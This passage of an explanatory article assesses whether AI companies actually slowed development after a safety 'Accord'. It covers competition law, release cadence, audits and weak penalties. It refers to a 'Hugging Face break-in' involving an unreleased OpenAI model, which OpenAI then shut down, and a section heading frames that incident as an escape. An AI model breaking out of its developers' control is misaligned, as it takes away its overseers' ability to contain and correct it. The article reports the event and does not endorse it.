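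Amodei accepts that some kinds of coordination would need government support. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for new laws or an exemption from competition law before addressing safety. Both can be right, since a company can invite evaluators or lengthen its tests without making an agreement with a rival. Companies may also lobby together for a law that slows them all. Competition law is therefore an obstacle to a private agreement to slow down, but it does not justify delaying most other safety measures. Slowing companies by law would also let legislators decide how to protect customers if slower competition kept prices high.

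### Whether anything slowed

Companies kept releasing new models. OpenAI launched a range of products on the day of the Accord, including a personal assistant. Artificial Analysis, a company that tests AI models, reported that Gemini 4 Neon, released on 18 November, was Google DeepMind's fourth model in seven weeks. Those seven weeks began at about the time Google signed.

But release dates are a delayed and unreliable measure of research. Neon came out only 67 days after Amodei's essay, so its training had probably begun before he called for a slowdown. Google could have cut its research in half in September and still released Neon on time. A company could also postpone its releases while continuing its research at full speed. Earlier in the summer, government restrictions led Anthropic to suspend two models for several weeks and OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6, but both companies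 could keep developing new models in the meantime.

There is some direct evidence that research slowed at two companies. After the Hugging Face break-in, OpenAI shut down the unreleased model involved and paused parts of its development of advanced models. The pause was evidently short and limited, since OpenAI soon released GPT-6 Astra and announced that a stronger, unreleased model had solved a Millennium Prize problem in mathematics. Anthropic postponed pretraining its next model, though this may not have slowed its research overall.

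Both companies acted without a binding agreement, which counts against the claim that no company can slow down at all on its own. But neither case shows that one company slowed because another had. To check whether that happened, evaluators would have to record when each company starts its large training runs and how much computing power it gives to capability research, and compare the figures with those from before September.

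### Compared with earlier escapes

The companies reached the Accord 63 days after the staff statement, which was quick by historical standards. Governments took 13 years to get from the first warning about CFCs to the Montreal Protocol. The closest parallel is the nuclear industry after Three Mile Island, when an accident at one company led every company to accept inspections. Amodei similarly urged every AI company to act as if the Hugging Face break-in had been its own.

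Of the conditions that helped earlier agreements last, having an acceptable alternative to the restricted activity is the easiest to meet. Companies that slow down can keep selling and improving their existing models, so they give up less than they would in a pause. Early detection of violations is possible but far from complete. Evaluators inside a company could notice a secret training run, but only Anthropic is known to have any at work. An auditor who checks a model's safety may never learn how fast the company is building the next one.

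The strongest parties have mixed incentives to keep an agreement. A leading company might welcome a slowdown that preserved its position, but investors are paying for growth. Anthropic's leaked prospectus set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion, and OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion while delaying its stock market listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". The American government also has reason for caution, since about 40 per cent of the stock market is tied to expectations about AI, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*.

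The Accord is weakest on penalties. Unlike a utility that defied INPO, an AI company that hasn't hired an auditor by 31 December risks little beyond embarrassment.
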